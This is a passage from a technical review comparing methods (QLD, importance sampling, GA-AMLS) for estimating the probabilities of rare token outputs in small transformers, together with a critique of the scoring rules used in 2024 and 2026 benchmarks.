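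These figures are for a positive estimate, and an accurate one can take far more samples. In the 1:2 case, most of the event's probability lies near a = t/√5 and b = 2t/√5. By the approximation in the second step, b reaches 2t/√5 only once in about p^(−4/5) samples, which is 16 million when p is one in a billion. With 100,000 samples, the accepted combinations come from the less common cases in which a is unusually large, and the estimate will usually be too low. With an even split, the values of a and b that typically produce the event are equally rare, so an accurate estimate doesn't take many more samples than a positive one.

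In the real network, a has one dimension and b has 511, so along most directions b would matter much more than a. Informally, Wu and Hilton say they need a direction about 256 times as important as the average one. The shortest accepting vector is certainly important, because the region is convex and so every activation in it goes at least as far along d as the nearest point. If the nearest point is 4 standard deviations from the origin, no activation with a first part below 4 can produce the target, whatever its remainder.

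The same choice of d can also make the outcome depend too heavily on the coefficient a. If the target had only one competing token, the acceptance region would be a half-space, and d would be perpendicular to its boundary. Whether the target had the highest logit would then depend on a alone, and recombination would give no benefit. QLD benefits from recombination only to the extent that the target has to beat several tokens at once and the remainder determines how high their logits are.

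### The presumption of independence

All of this assumes that a first part from one input can go with a remainder from another. The justification comes from Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, an earlier paper from the Alignment Research Center. If we have estimates for the probabilities of two events and know nothing about how they are related, the presumption is to multiply them:

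Pr[A and B] ≈ Pr[A] × Pr[B].

This is a default estimate, and anyone who finds a connection between A and B should revise it.

Their main example is the twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody knows how to calculate exactly how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but multiplying the two probabilities suggests that there are about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. Some connections between the two events are known. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent.

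The same argument fails for x and x + 1. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only consecutive primes. But the argument predicts roughly as many such pairs as twin primes and, taken further, assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the probabilities in such an argument don't account for the chance that someone will later notice a connection.

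They also apply the presumption to small logic circuits, which are closer to neural networks. One of their circuits outputs 1 on two of its eight possible inputs, a probability of 0.25. Treating the inputs of every gate as independent gives 30/64, or about 0.47. This estimate is too high because two gates that feed into the output share an input and tend to agree. More accurate estimates would keep track of such correlations. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which continues this work, describes an estimator that might start by assuming that all the parts of an expression are independent and then update its estimate as it accounts for particular dependencies.

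QLD is a crude version of this procedure. It whitens the activations to remove correlations, then assumes there are no other dependencies. It has no later step for finding dependencies and revising the estimate. It also relies more on sampling than Christiano and colleagues intended. They wanted to estimate a quantity by analysing how it is computed instead of running simulations. QLD runs the model to measure the distribution of each part and assumes independence only to combine the two parts.

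### Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other

Two quantities are uncorrelated if knowing one doesn't help to predict the other with a straight line. Independence is a stronger condition, which requires that knowing one doesn't help to predict the other in any way. In the earlier example, the two parts are uncorrelated across the four activations, but they aren't independent, because whenever one part is 3 the other is 0. If the network can produce only those four activations, the target never wins, and QLD's estimate of 1/16 is entirely an artefact of the swapping.

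The error can be just as large in the other direction. Suppose a and b are single numbers that usually equal +1 or −1, but each equals +10 or −10 on one input in 10,000. Each sign is an independent coin flip, so the correlation between a and b is zero. The target wins only when both are +10. How often that happens depends on whether the large values occur on the same inputs.

| When large values occur | Correlation | True probability | Probability after recombination |
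|---|---|---|---|
| Always in both parts together | 0 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Independently in each part | 0 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Never in both parts together | 0 | 0 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

Recombination gives the same answer in all three cases because it uses only the separate distributions of a and b, which don't change. In the first case the answer is 10,000 times too low. Naive sampling would do better there, since 65,536 samples would contain one or two wins on average. Whitening can't distinguish the cases either, because correlation depends on the average product of a and b, and the random signs make the positive and negative products cancel, however closely their sizes are linked.

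More samples make the measured distributions of a and b more accurate, but they don't fix this kind of error, because the estimate still converges to the wrong value. Because QLD stopped improving in longer runs, Wu and Hilton concluded that a poor independence assumption was limiting its accuracy.

If the activations were jointly Gaussian, zero correlation would imply independence and whitening would be enough. Parulekar and Liu argue that language model activations are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few dominant entries, and their method, GA-AMLS, fits a heavier-tailed distribution. They found that QLD's errors on rare tokens were mainly overestimates, which were largest for the rarest tokens. The table's last row also shows an overestimate, where extreme values of the two parts coincide less often than they would if the parts were independent.

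Part of the cause may be LayerNorm, a step that rescales each activation to a standard size before the network computes the logits. After rescaling, an activation that is very large in one direction can't be as large in others. QLD takes its activations from after this step, so it can combine a large first part with a large remainder from another input and produce an activation bigger than any the network could generate. Parulekar and Liu avoid this problem by modelling activations before LayerNorm and applying the rescaling afterwards.

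## The 2024 experiments on small transformers

Wu and Hilton compared the four methods by having each estimate the same known probabilities with a budget of about 65,000 model runs. On average, both importance samplers beat both extrapolation methods at every model size, although the ranking varied a good deal between kinds of input.

### Models, inputs and targets

The three models have one, two and four layers and were trained on web text and Python code. They come from TransformerLens, an open-source library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom for studying the internals of language models. The unembedding matrix alone has 512 × 48,262 entries, or about 25 million, so the figure of roughly a million parameters that Hilton gave in his talk is too low as a total count. The models are still thousands of times smaller than current commercial models.

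Wu and Hilton tested each model on eight input distributions.

| Name | What a random input contains | Role |
|---|---|---|
| hex | Hexadecimal characters | development |
| camel | Python tokens in CamelCase | development |
| colon | Python tokens, with a colon at the end | development |
| if | Python tokens, with "if" at the start | development |
| caps | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capital letters and punctuation | held out |
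| english | English words | held out |
| spanish | Spanish tokens | held out |
| icl | A prompt for in-context learning, in which the model has to pick up a pattern from examples | held out |

In all eight distributions, the tokens are independent, but different positions can have different distributions, which allows every colon input to end in a colon. Wu and Hilton developed the methods using only the first four distributions and ran them on the other four once the methods were final, so they couldn't have designed a method around the quirks of those inputs. However, they tuned the samplers' temperatures separately for each distribution, including the held-out ones, using tokens more common than the test tokens.

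To measure the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and counted how often each token had the highest logit. One such count covers the whole vocabulary, but it takes 65,536 times as many runs as the budget allows for a single estimate. For each combination of model and distribution, they randomly picked 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The hex distribution had too few such tokens in the two larger models, which left 159 targets for the two-layer model and 135 for the four-layer one. The 24 combinations gave 5,926 targets in total.

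The measured probabilities are much more reliable for the more common tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁵ is output about 43,000 times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability is accurate to about half a per cent. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ is expected to be output only about four times, and Parulekar and Liu put the standard error there at 48 per cent. The selection rule also biases the sample slightly. A token must be output at least five times to reach a measured probability of 10⁻⁹, and one whose real probability is half that has about a 7 per cent chance of doing so. Its "true" probability in the test would then be more than twice the real one, and a perfect estimate would look too low. These errors are small compared with those of the estimation methods, which were typically off by a factor of five or more.

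Each method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ model calls, but some methods used more computation per call than others. ITGIS and MHIS compute a gradient for the inputs they sample, and a backward pass through a network usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. GLD and QLD only run the model forwards, so QLD used less computation for any single target than the samplers did. The results for longer QLD runs, described below, suggest that this difference didn't determine the outcome of the comparison.

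### Itakura–Saito loss

Ordinary squared error would be a poor way to score these estimates. Suppose a method gives ten times the true probability for two tokens, one with probability 10⁻⁵ and one with probability 10⁻⁹. The squared error for the first is 100 million times the squared error for the second, so the rarer token would have practically no effect on the average. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

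loss = r − ln r − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate is exactly right, and a tenfold error in a given direction gives the same loss at a probability of 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. However, a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate give very different losses.

| Size of the error | Loss if the estimate is too low | Loss if the estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Factor of 10 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
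| Factor of 100 | 94 | 3.6 |
| Factor of 1,000 | 992 | 5.9 |

For large errors, the loss from an underestimate grows in proportion to the error factor, while the loss from an overestimate grows only with the factor's logarithm. One estimate that is a thousand times too low adds as much loss as about 700 estimates that are each ten times too high. An estimate of exactly zero makes both r and the loss infinite.

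Squaring the difference between the logarithms of the estimate and the truth also puts errors on a relative scale. This measure is symmetric and easier to read than Itakura–Saito loss, but it isn't a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a forecaster does best by reporting the expected probability. Suppose that, given the available evidence, an output is equally likely to have probability 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The expected probability is the average, about 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the report that minimizes expected squared error in logarithms is 10⁻⁷, which is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale and 50 times below the average. Under Itakura–Saito loss, a report of 10⁻⁷ has an expected loss of about 49, and a report of 5 × 10⁻⁶ has an expected loss of 3.9, the lowest possible.

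The average is the right estimate to report when the aim is to bound the chance of a disaster, because the more dangerous possibility contributes nearly all the risk. But the loss penalizes overestimates less than underestimates, so it favors methods that err on the high side.

The Alignment Research Center's announcement inverts the ratio, dividing the estimate by the true value. This is presumably a slip, because the formula as printed would penalize overestimates more than underestimates and wouldn't be a proper scoring rule, though the same footnote says the loss is one.

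### A correction fitted before scoring

The samplers often returned zero, and a single zero would have given a method an infinite average loss. Wu and Hilton therefore passed every estimate x through a correction before scoring it:

x → a·x^c + b.

They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss, separately for each method, model and distribution. A positive b turns a zero estimate into b, so the loss stays finite. To keep a token's true probability from influencing its score, they used leave-one-out validation. For each token, they fitted the three constants to all the other tokens and then applied them to the one left out. With around 256 tokens and only three constants, there is little room for overfitting. The procedure requires the true probabilities of the other tokens, and Parulekar and Liu object that a developer facing a real rare failure wouldn't have them.

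Besides removing zeros, the correction can fix large systematic errors. If a method always returns a tenth of the true probability, setting a to 10 makes its estimates exact. The exponent c can also correct a bias that grows with rarity. Suppose a method is right at 10⁻⁵, ten times too high at 10⁻⁷ and a hundred times too high at 10⁻⁹. Squaring its estimates and multiplying by 100,000 recovers all three true values. QLD may well have benefited from this, since its overestimates tend to be largest for the rarest tokens. The scores in the 2024 comparison therefore reflect how closely a method's estimates track the true probabilities from token to token, and give little indication of whether its uncorrected estimates are reliable.

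The correction also greatly reduces the penalty for estimates of zero. Suppose the tokens' probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and a sampler gives the exact probability of every token above 10⁻⁷ and zero for every token below it. Its raw loss would be infinite, but a correction that sets b to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ would bring its average loss to about 0.4, much better than any of the four methods achieved. Yet a tester who relied on the uncorrected estimates would have no warning about half of the outputs.

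With this correction, naive sampling is close to guessing the same value for every target. If the targets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only about 6 per cent of them would appear even once in 65,536 random inputs. The rest get an estimate of zero, which the correction replaces with the same number b. Wu and Hilton therefore used the best constant guess in place of naive sampling.

### Average results

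The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss of each method, where lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The correction can multiply all of a method's estimates by any factor, and the loss is lowest when that factor makes the average of r equal to 1. The first and last terms of the loss then cancel on average, leaving the average of −ln r, which is how far the corrected estimates are above the truth on a logarithmic scale. Apart from the small effect of leaving one token out, a loss of 1.48 therefore means that MHIS's corrected estimates in the four-layer model were too high by a factor of about 4.4 on geometric average, compared with 8.7 for QLD and 13.7 for the constant guess. These overestimates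 aren't evidence that the samplers' raw estimates were too high, because the correction raises every method's estimates to avoid the heavy penalty on underestimates.

Wu and Hilton also report the squared error between the natural logarithms of the estimated and true probabilities, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Taking the square root of the average and exponentiating it gives a typical error factor. In the four-layer model, this factor is about 14 for the constant guess, 9 for QLD, 7 for ITGIS and 5 for MHIS. For an output with a true probability of one in 10 million, an error factor of 5 means an estimate of about one in 2 million or one in 50 million.

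The constant guess's factor of 14 reflects the spread of the true probabilities, since numbers spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ typically lie a factor of about 14 from their midpoint. MHIS accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variance in the logarithms of the true probabilities, ITGIS for a bit under half, and QLD for about 30 per cent. Even the best method therefore left about 40 per cent of the variance unexplained, in a setting designed to be as convenient as possible.

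GLD hardly improved on the constant guess, although it has its own curve fitted to known probabilities. Its failure fits Hilton's account of the origin of QLD. The team first modelled the logits as Gaussian and found that the body of the distribution was a poor guide to its tails. The useful part of the Gaussian model was that it let them split the activations in two, and they kept this split in QLD without the Gaussian assumption.

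Researchers at the Alignment Research Center had hoped for a different ranking. They were more interested in activation extrapolation and left out more advanced samplers for that reason, so they seem unlikely to have designed the test to favour ITGIS and MHIS. However, Hilton said they worked hard on the samplers because good ones would be useful whether or not activation extrapolation succeeded. He summed up the results by saying that black-box methods were "kind of in the lead", with QLD still well ahead of random sampling.

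### Why MHIS overtook ITGIS

ITGIS had the lowest loss in the one-layer model. MHIS did slightly better than ITGIS in the two-layer model and much better in the four-layer model. Compared with the constant guess, ITGIS cut the loss by 45 per cent with one layer and 27 per cent with four, while MHIS cut it by 38 per cent with one layer and 44 per cent with four.

Wu and Hilton attribute the change to interactions between tokens. They believe larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions and are more likely to have complex behaviours that depend on several tokens at once. ITGIS averages these interactions away, whereas MHIS keeps them because it scores whole inputs. More layers plausibly make such interactions more common, since a second layer can act on comparisons between tokens that the first layer has made.

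The explanation agrees with how the two samplers work, but the experiments don't test it directly. Testing it would require measuring how strongly tokens interact in each model and checking whether ITGIS does worse where they interact more. The trend is also weak evidence about larger models, because it comes from only three models. MHIS did slightly worse with two layers than with one, then improved with four.

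The explanation does not account for QLD either. QLD makes no linear approximation to the network, yet its advantage over the constant guess also shrank as the models grew, from a 32 per cent lower loss in the one-layer model to an 18 per cent lower loss in the four-layer model. One speculative reason is that the two parts into which QLD splits an activation depend on each other more strongly in deeper models.

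### Results by input distribution

The results varied a lot around these averages. QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, the spanish distribution with the one-layer model. But it beat MHIS in six combinations and ITGIS in five, so using either sampler everywhere would sometimes have given a higher loss than QLD.

QLD came first only once, so when it beat one sampler, the other sampler nearly always beat it. ITGIS and MHIS therefore tended to fail on different inputs, and together they were considerably stronger than either alone. To exploit this, a tester would need a way to tell which sampler to trust. The tester could compare them on more common tokens, as Wu and Hilton did to set the temperatures, but the better sampler at a probability of 10⁻⁴ may not be the better one at 10⁻⁸.

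When Hilton presented the results, an audience member asked why QLD's losses were "all over the place". Hilton replied that each point on the graph represented an input distribution and that some distributions were probably much harder than others. Difficulty can be only part of the explanation, because the methods rank in a different order on different distributions. A method's performance evidently also depends on how well it suits the kind of input.

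QLD's only first place was on Spanish text, a held-out distribution, so it can't be the result of designing the method around those inputs. But one win in 24 is weak evidence of a real strength on Spanish text, especially since QLD came first on it in only one of the three models. The 24 combinations are also far from independent, because they reuse the same eight distributions and three models that share the same kind of training data. The average ranking is more trustworthy than any single result, but it covers a small and rather arbitrary set of inputs, and a different eight distributions could have widened or narrowed the gap.

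The error in the public code may also have made QLD's scores somewhat worse, because Wu and Hilton ran the method before Parulekar and Liu corrected the code.

### QLD with more samples

Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more samples than the fixed budget allowed, to test whether it had lost the comparison because it needed more samples or because it converged to the wrong answer. Its loss fell at first, then levelled off above the losses that the importance samplers had reached within the ordinary budget.

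This result suggests that the budget does not explain QLD's position. The remaining error comes from the independence assumption, so taking more samples would not remove it.

The fitted correction removes any error that raises every estimate by the same factor or grows steadily with rarity. The error left at the plateau must therefore vary irregularly from token to token, with the independence assumption failing badly for some targets and hardly at all for others. Calibrating QLD on tokens with known probabilities wouldn't remove this error. Reducing it would require finding out which parts of the activation depend on each other and including those dependencies in the estimate.

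The plateau shows that more samples alone would not have let QLD catch up with the scores the samplers already had. It doesn't show that the samplers would have kept improving with a practical amount of compute. Their errors would shrink in a long enough run, but perhaps very slowly, because a sampler may almost never draw the hits it has missed.

### Limits of the benchmark

The input tokens are independent of each other, which is unrealistic and favors the samplers, since both rely on that independence. Real prompts have grammar and subject matter, and changing one token at a time in a coherent document mostly produces text that nobody would write. The Alignment Research Center suggests using a separate generative model as the input distribution, so that the inputs resemble real text and still have an exact definition. The samplers would need to be adapted for this, and we can't tell from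 the 2024 experiments how much of their advantage would remain.

The event is also narrow, since each run of the model produces one token that either is the target or isn't. The failures that worry the Alignment Research Center would more likely unfold over long stretches of generated text or through actions in the outside world, such as forming a plan and carrying it out. QLD depends on a single final activation that decides the outcome, and there isn't one when each new token becomes part of the next input. The samplers depend on a gradient of the target logit, and an event such as "the plan causes harm" has no logit.

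The ranking of the two samplers changed between the one-layer and four-layer models, so there is little reason to expect the full ranking of methods to hold in a network with a hundred layers.

The choice of targets also leaves out the cases for which Wu and Hilton devised activation extrapolation, such as outputs that random sampling would miss or whose triggering inputs are hard to find by search. Every target was the model's output on at least five of 4.3 billion random inputs, because fewer occurrences would not have given a reliable probability to compare estimates with. No target was chosen because its triggering inputs were hard to find by search. A benchmark that relies on counted probabilities can hardly include such cases, so importance sampling's better results apply to rare outputs that a large enough random sample can find.

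## The 2026 re-evaluation with a different scoring rule

Importance sampling won the 2024 comparison, which scored estimates after adjusting them with a fitted correction. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without the correction, using the same three transformers, eight input distributions and range of target probabilities. On the raw estimates, QLD beat both ITGIS and MHIS by a wide margin. Parulekar and Liu also tested their own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which moves step by step towards the rare event inside a distribution fitted to the model's activations. GA-AMLS did best under one version of their scoring rule and lost to QLD under another.

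### The objection to the fitted correction

Parulekar and Liu object that fitting the 2024 correction requires true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. They accept that a benchmark needs true probabilities to score the estimates, but they don't think it should also use them to adjust the estimates before scoring. The adjustment also hides estimates of zero.

The objection is fair for anyone who wants to use a method's estimates uncorrected, but it's weaker against the 2024 ranking. A developer can measure the probabilities of more common outputs by plain sampling and fit the correction's three constants to those. GA-AMLS's designers tuned it in a similar way, on 100 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. It's uncertain whether constants fitted in that range would suit outputs a thousand times rarer. The constant that replaces zeros is the most doubtful,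 because the samplers should return far fewer zeros for common tokens than for rare ones.

### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for a zero estimate, so scoring raw estimates requires a different formula. Write q for the true probability of a target and p for the estimate. The Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss starts from

B(q, p) = ∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, with t running from q to p.

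The integral adds up the distance from the truth at every value between the truth and the estimate, and divides each contribution by (t + ε)^α. The divisor is smallest near zero, so errors in that direction count for more. The score on a benchmark with n targets is a weighted average:

(1/n) · Σ q^(α − 2 − γ) · B(q, p).

The constant α controls how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate by the same factor. At α = 1.5 the two cost the same, and above 1.5 the underestimate costs more. If ε and γ are zero, α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss of 2024. For α = 1.5 the formula also becomes simple. An estimate m times the truth has a loss of

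2(√m + 1/√m − 2),

which doesn't change if m becomes 1/m. A tenfold error costs 3.0 in either direction, and a thousandfold error costs 59.

The second constant, γ, sets how much extra weight rarer targets get. For the same relative error, a target with probability 10⁻⁹ counts ten times as much as one with probability 10⁻⁸ when γ = 1, and about the same when γ = 0. The averages below use γ = 0 except where stated. Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 and γ = 0 for a neutral benchmark, and an α between 3 and 6 with a γ between 1 and 2 for an audit of catastrophic risks.

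The third constant, ε, keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. It has the same effect as adding ε to both the truth and the estimate before using the formula without it, so a zero estimate gets about the same loss as an estimate equal to ε. A larger ε reduces the loss for zero estimates but makes the loss depend more on how rare the target is. Parulekar and Liu prove a bound on this distortion. At α = 1.5, their ε of 3.5 × 10⁻¹² keeps it below 5 per cent for errors of up to a factor of ten. The bound doesn't cover zero estimates, the case for which they introduced ε, because a zero estimate is wrong by an unlimited factor.

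B alone is a proper scoring rule, but the weight in front of it can make the full loss improper, although they present the loss as proper. In the earlier example, an output is equally likely to have probability 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹, and a proper rule favours reporting the average, about 5 × 10⁻⁶. At the neutral setting, α = 1.5, the weight is 1/√q, which makes the rarer possibility count 100 times as much as the other. The expected loss is then about 69 for reporting 5 × 10⁻⁶ and about 16 for reporting 10⁻⁷, so this setting favours 10⁻⁷, as squared error in logarithms does.

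Squared error in logarithms is lowest when every estimate equals the true probability, yet Parulekar and Liu class it as improper. They argue that the weight is harmless because the weighted average has its minimum at the same point, but by their own classification that property does not make a score proper. At α = 2 and γ = 0 the weight is 1 for every target, so the problem does not arise.

### The new ranking

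The table gives the average SPB loss over the eight input distributions. Lower losses are better. At α = 2, ε is 3.3 × 10⁻¹³.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
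| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

At α = 1.5, QLD had a lower loss than MHIS in all 24 combinations of model and distribution, and a lower loss than ITGIS in 22. GA-AMLS had the lowest loss in 19. In the two-layer model, GA-AMLS and QLD had nearly the same average loss because of the hex distribution, where GA-AMLS had a loss of 273 and QLD had 66. Over the other seven distributions, the average loss in that model was 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD.

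At α = 2, QLD had the lowest loss in every combination. Parulekar and Liu attribute the change in ranking to the direction of each method's errors. QLD mostly overestimates, which adds little to the loss at α = 2, while GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low. QLD can also be far too low. Its average loss on hex in the two-layer model was 14,600, which is possible only if at least one estimate was more than 14,000 times too low.

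The two reversals have different causes. The choice of α decides whether QLD or GA-AMLS comes first, but it doesn't explain why both samplers fell behind QLD, because the loss at α = 2 is the 2024 loss with a small ε added. For the second reversal, the main change is that nobody corrected the estimates. QLD also ran with a repaired tolerance check, which improved its results by an amount the comparison doesn't isolate. The samplers kept their 2024 temperatures.

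### What a zero costs

Putting numbers into the formula shows how far the samplers' scores depend on their zeros.

| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| Zero, true probability 10⁻⁹ | 30 | 3,000 |
| Zero, true probability 10⁻⁷ | 334 | 303,000 |
| Zero, true probability 10⁻⁵ | 3,400 | 30 million |

Under the supposedly symmetric setting, an estimate of zero for an output with probability 10⁻⁵ adds as much to the loss as 57 overestimates by a factor of 1,000, and more than 100 times as much as a zero at 10⁻⁹. The weighting was meant to make the loss depend on relative error alone, and a zero is the same relative error at any probability. The two zeros should therefore add the same amount, even though missing a fairly common output is a worse failure than missing a very rare one. In a distribution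 with 256 targets, a single zero at 10⁻⁵ adds 13 to the average at α = 1.5, which is most of GA-AMLS's score in the one-layer model. At α = 2 it adds about 118,000.

An estimator that returned zero for every target would score about 600 at α = 1.5, assuming the targets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each frequency band for which Parulekar and Liu give counts. The samplers' averages of 225 to 707 are of the same order of magnitude, although the same samplers tracked the differences between tokens better than QLD did in 2024.

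ITGIS's score of 707 in the four-layer model is higher than zero estimates alone should produce. Either some of its estimates were far too high, which should be rare for an unbiased sampler, or the calculation used a smaller ε than stated. A smaller ε would increase the penalty for every zero estimate.

QLD's scores are consistent with enormous overestimates. Its average score in the one-layer model was 67, which is higher than it would have been if every token's estimate were 1,000 times too high. On that model's rarest targets, which occurred between 5 and 19 times in 4.3 billion runs, its average was 139, which corresponds to estimates about 5,000 times too high.

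### Scoring a constant guess

The 2026 tables leave out the constant guess that served as a baseline in 2024, but the formula gives its score.

Suppose a tester ignores the model and guesses 1 in 10 million for every token. All the true probabilities lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so this guess is never wrong by more than a factor of 100, and its loss at α = 1.5 never exceeds about 16. Every average in the table is higher than that maximum. Under the same assumption about how targets are spread, the guess's average loss would be about 4.6.

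That guess relies on knowing the range, which the benchmark fixes in advance but a real user wouldn't know. A guess of 1 in 65,536, the smallest positive estimate that naive sampling could return with this budget, doesn't require that knowledge. It would score about 60 at α = 1.5, comparable to QLD's 67, 54 and 47 on the three models. At α = 2 it would score about 4.6, better than QLD on all three.

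The table compares the scores in the two-layer model at α = 1.5, grouped by how often the token was the top choice in the 4.3 billion reference runs. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Occurrences | True probability | QLD | GA-AMLS | Always 1 in 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 1–5 × 10⁻⁹ | 108 | 18 | 161 |
| 20 to 49 | 5–12 × 10⁻⁹ | 76 | 17 | 88 |
| 50 to 199 | 1–5 × 10⁻⁸ | 51 | 21 | 48 |
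| 200 to 1,999 | 5–47 × 10⁻⁸ | 36 | 28 | 18 |
| 2,000 or more | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 15 | 89 | 3 |

QLD's scores follow a pattern similar to the constant guess's, but GA-AMLS scores far better than the guess on the rarest tokens and far worse on the most common ones, where a few deep underestimates greatly worsen its score.

These figures undermine the reversal between QLD and the samplers. QLD's lead depends on taking zeros literally, which makes it a poor reason to prefer QLD, because a tester who gets a zero from ITGIS knows that it isn't the real probability. The tester could simply replace each zero with 1 in 65,536, which doesn't require knowing any true probabilities. Even a sampler that found nothing for any target would then score about 60, level with QLD. The replacement wouldn't help with estimates that are positive but far too low, so it is unclear how much the samplers' actual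 scores would improve.

The corrected 2024 scores favor estimates that rise and fall with the true probabilities, while uncorrected scores depend mostly on being near the right order of magnitude, which a constant estimate can achieve. A user would need estimates that do both. GA-AMLS plausibly gets near the right order of magnitude, at least for rare tokens. It is less clear that its estimates follow the true probabilities, because its errors vary so much from token to token. Across groups of test tokens, the standard deviation of its error ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of more than 1,000, compared with 4 to about 60 for QLD. A fitted correction can't remove this scatter, so GA-AMLS might well do worse than MHIS under the 2024 procedure.

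### Sensitivity to ε and to noisy references

Since ε largely determines the penalty for an estimate of zero, Parulekar and Liu repeated the scoring with values of ε spanning four orders of magnitude. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS still had the lowest loss in the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD in the two-layer model at every value. At α = 2, QLD still led at the main setting of ε and at every larger value.

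The samplers' scores depend on ε, the number that stands in for an estimate of zero. Raising ε a hundredfold reduces the penalty for a zero estimate from about 3,400 to about 330 when the true probability is 10⁻⁵, and from 30 to about 1 when it is 10⁻⁹. At the largest values of ε in the sweep, the samplers' position relative to the other two methods shifted, even though the estimates were the same.

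The reference probabilities are also noisy. Their standard error is 48 per cent at 10⁻⁹, about 15 per cent at 10⁻⁸ and 5 per cent at 10⁻⁷. This noise alone has little effect on the score. At α = 1.5, a perfect estimate scored against a reference 50 per cent too high would lose less than 0.1. The noise matters more when the premium γ is above zero, because the premium gives the most weight to the least reliable references.

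As a check, Parulekar and Liu dropped the targets with fewer than 20 occurrences, and then those with fewer than 50. GA-AMLS's lead over QLD at α = 1.5 was no longer uniform. In the two-layer model, pooling all the remaining tokens with at least 50 occurrences gives QLD an average of about 31 and GA-AMLS about 51. The change comes partly from removing noise and partly from removing the rare tokens on which GA-AMLS does best. Tokens with 50 to 199 occurrences have fairly reliable references, and GA-AMLS still beat QLD on them in all three models. It also stayed ahead after both filters when γ was 1 or 2. GA-AMLS's advantage on rare tokens therefore looks real, but whether it is the better method overall depends on how many rare tokens the benchmark contains.

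### Multilevel splitting

GA-AMLS belongs to a family of methods that estimate the probability of a very rare event by breaking it into a series of fairly common ones. For example, the probability that a random walker reaches the top of a mountain is the fraction of walkers who reach the first hut, times the fraction of those walkers who then reach the second, and so on to the top. If there are nine stages and one in ten of the walkers who start each stage completes it, the probability of reaching the top is one in a billion.

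In symbols, give every input x a score s(x) that reaches 0 exactly when the event happens, and choose rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0. Then

Pr[s ≥ 0] = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_(K−1)].

The technique, called multilevel splitting, dates to 1951 work by H. Kahn and T. E. Harris on particles passing through matter. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used an adaptive version to estimate how often small random changes to an input make a neural network go wrong. They chose it over importance sampling because importance sampling works poorly when inputs have many dimensions.

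In one test, Webb and colleagues used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide and 500 properties that the network should satisfy. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of these properties could fail. Naive sampling with 10 billion inputs found no failures for the 8 that fail most rarely. The splitting method found failures for all 172, and a typical run took about 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes. Webb and colleagues also added a stopping rule for events that may be impossible. The method stops and returns zero once its running product falls below a chosen minimum.

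Splitting requires making small changes to a sample, which is easy for images because a pixel can become slightly brighter. Parulekar and Liu consider text a poor fit because tokens are discrete, so they moved the whole procedure into activation space. This may not have been necessary, since MHIS already takes a random walk through token strings by changing one token at a time, and splitting could use the same moves. That version would still have to reach real inputs that trigger the output, which was Wu and Hilton's reservation about Webb and colleagues' method. Working with activations avoids that requirement but replaces the true distribution with a fitted one.

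### GA-AMLS step by step

For one target token, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs, record the final activation of each before LayerNorm, and whiten these activations as QLD does.
2. Fit a probability distribution to the whitened activations. The default treats the coordinates as independent and gives each one a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian.
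3. Draw 2,000 starting points from the recorded activations. Score each by applying LayerNorm, computing the logits, and subtracting the highest rival logit from the target's.
4. Set the first level at the 60th percentile of the scores, or at 0 if that percentile is already positive. Record the fraction of points at or above the level.
5. Discard the points below the level and copy survivors at random until there are 2,000 points again.
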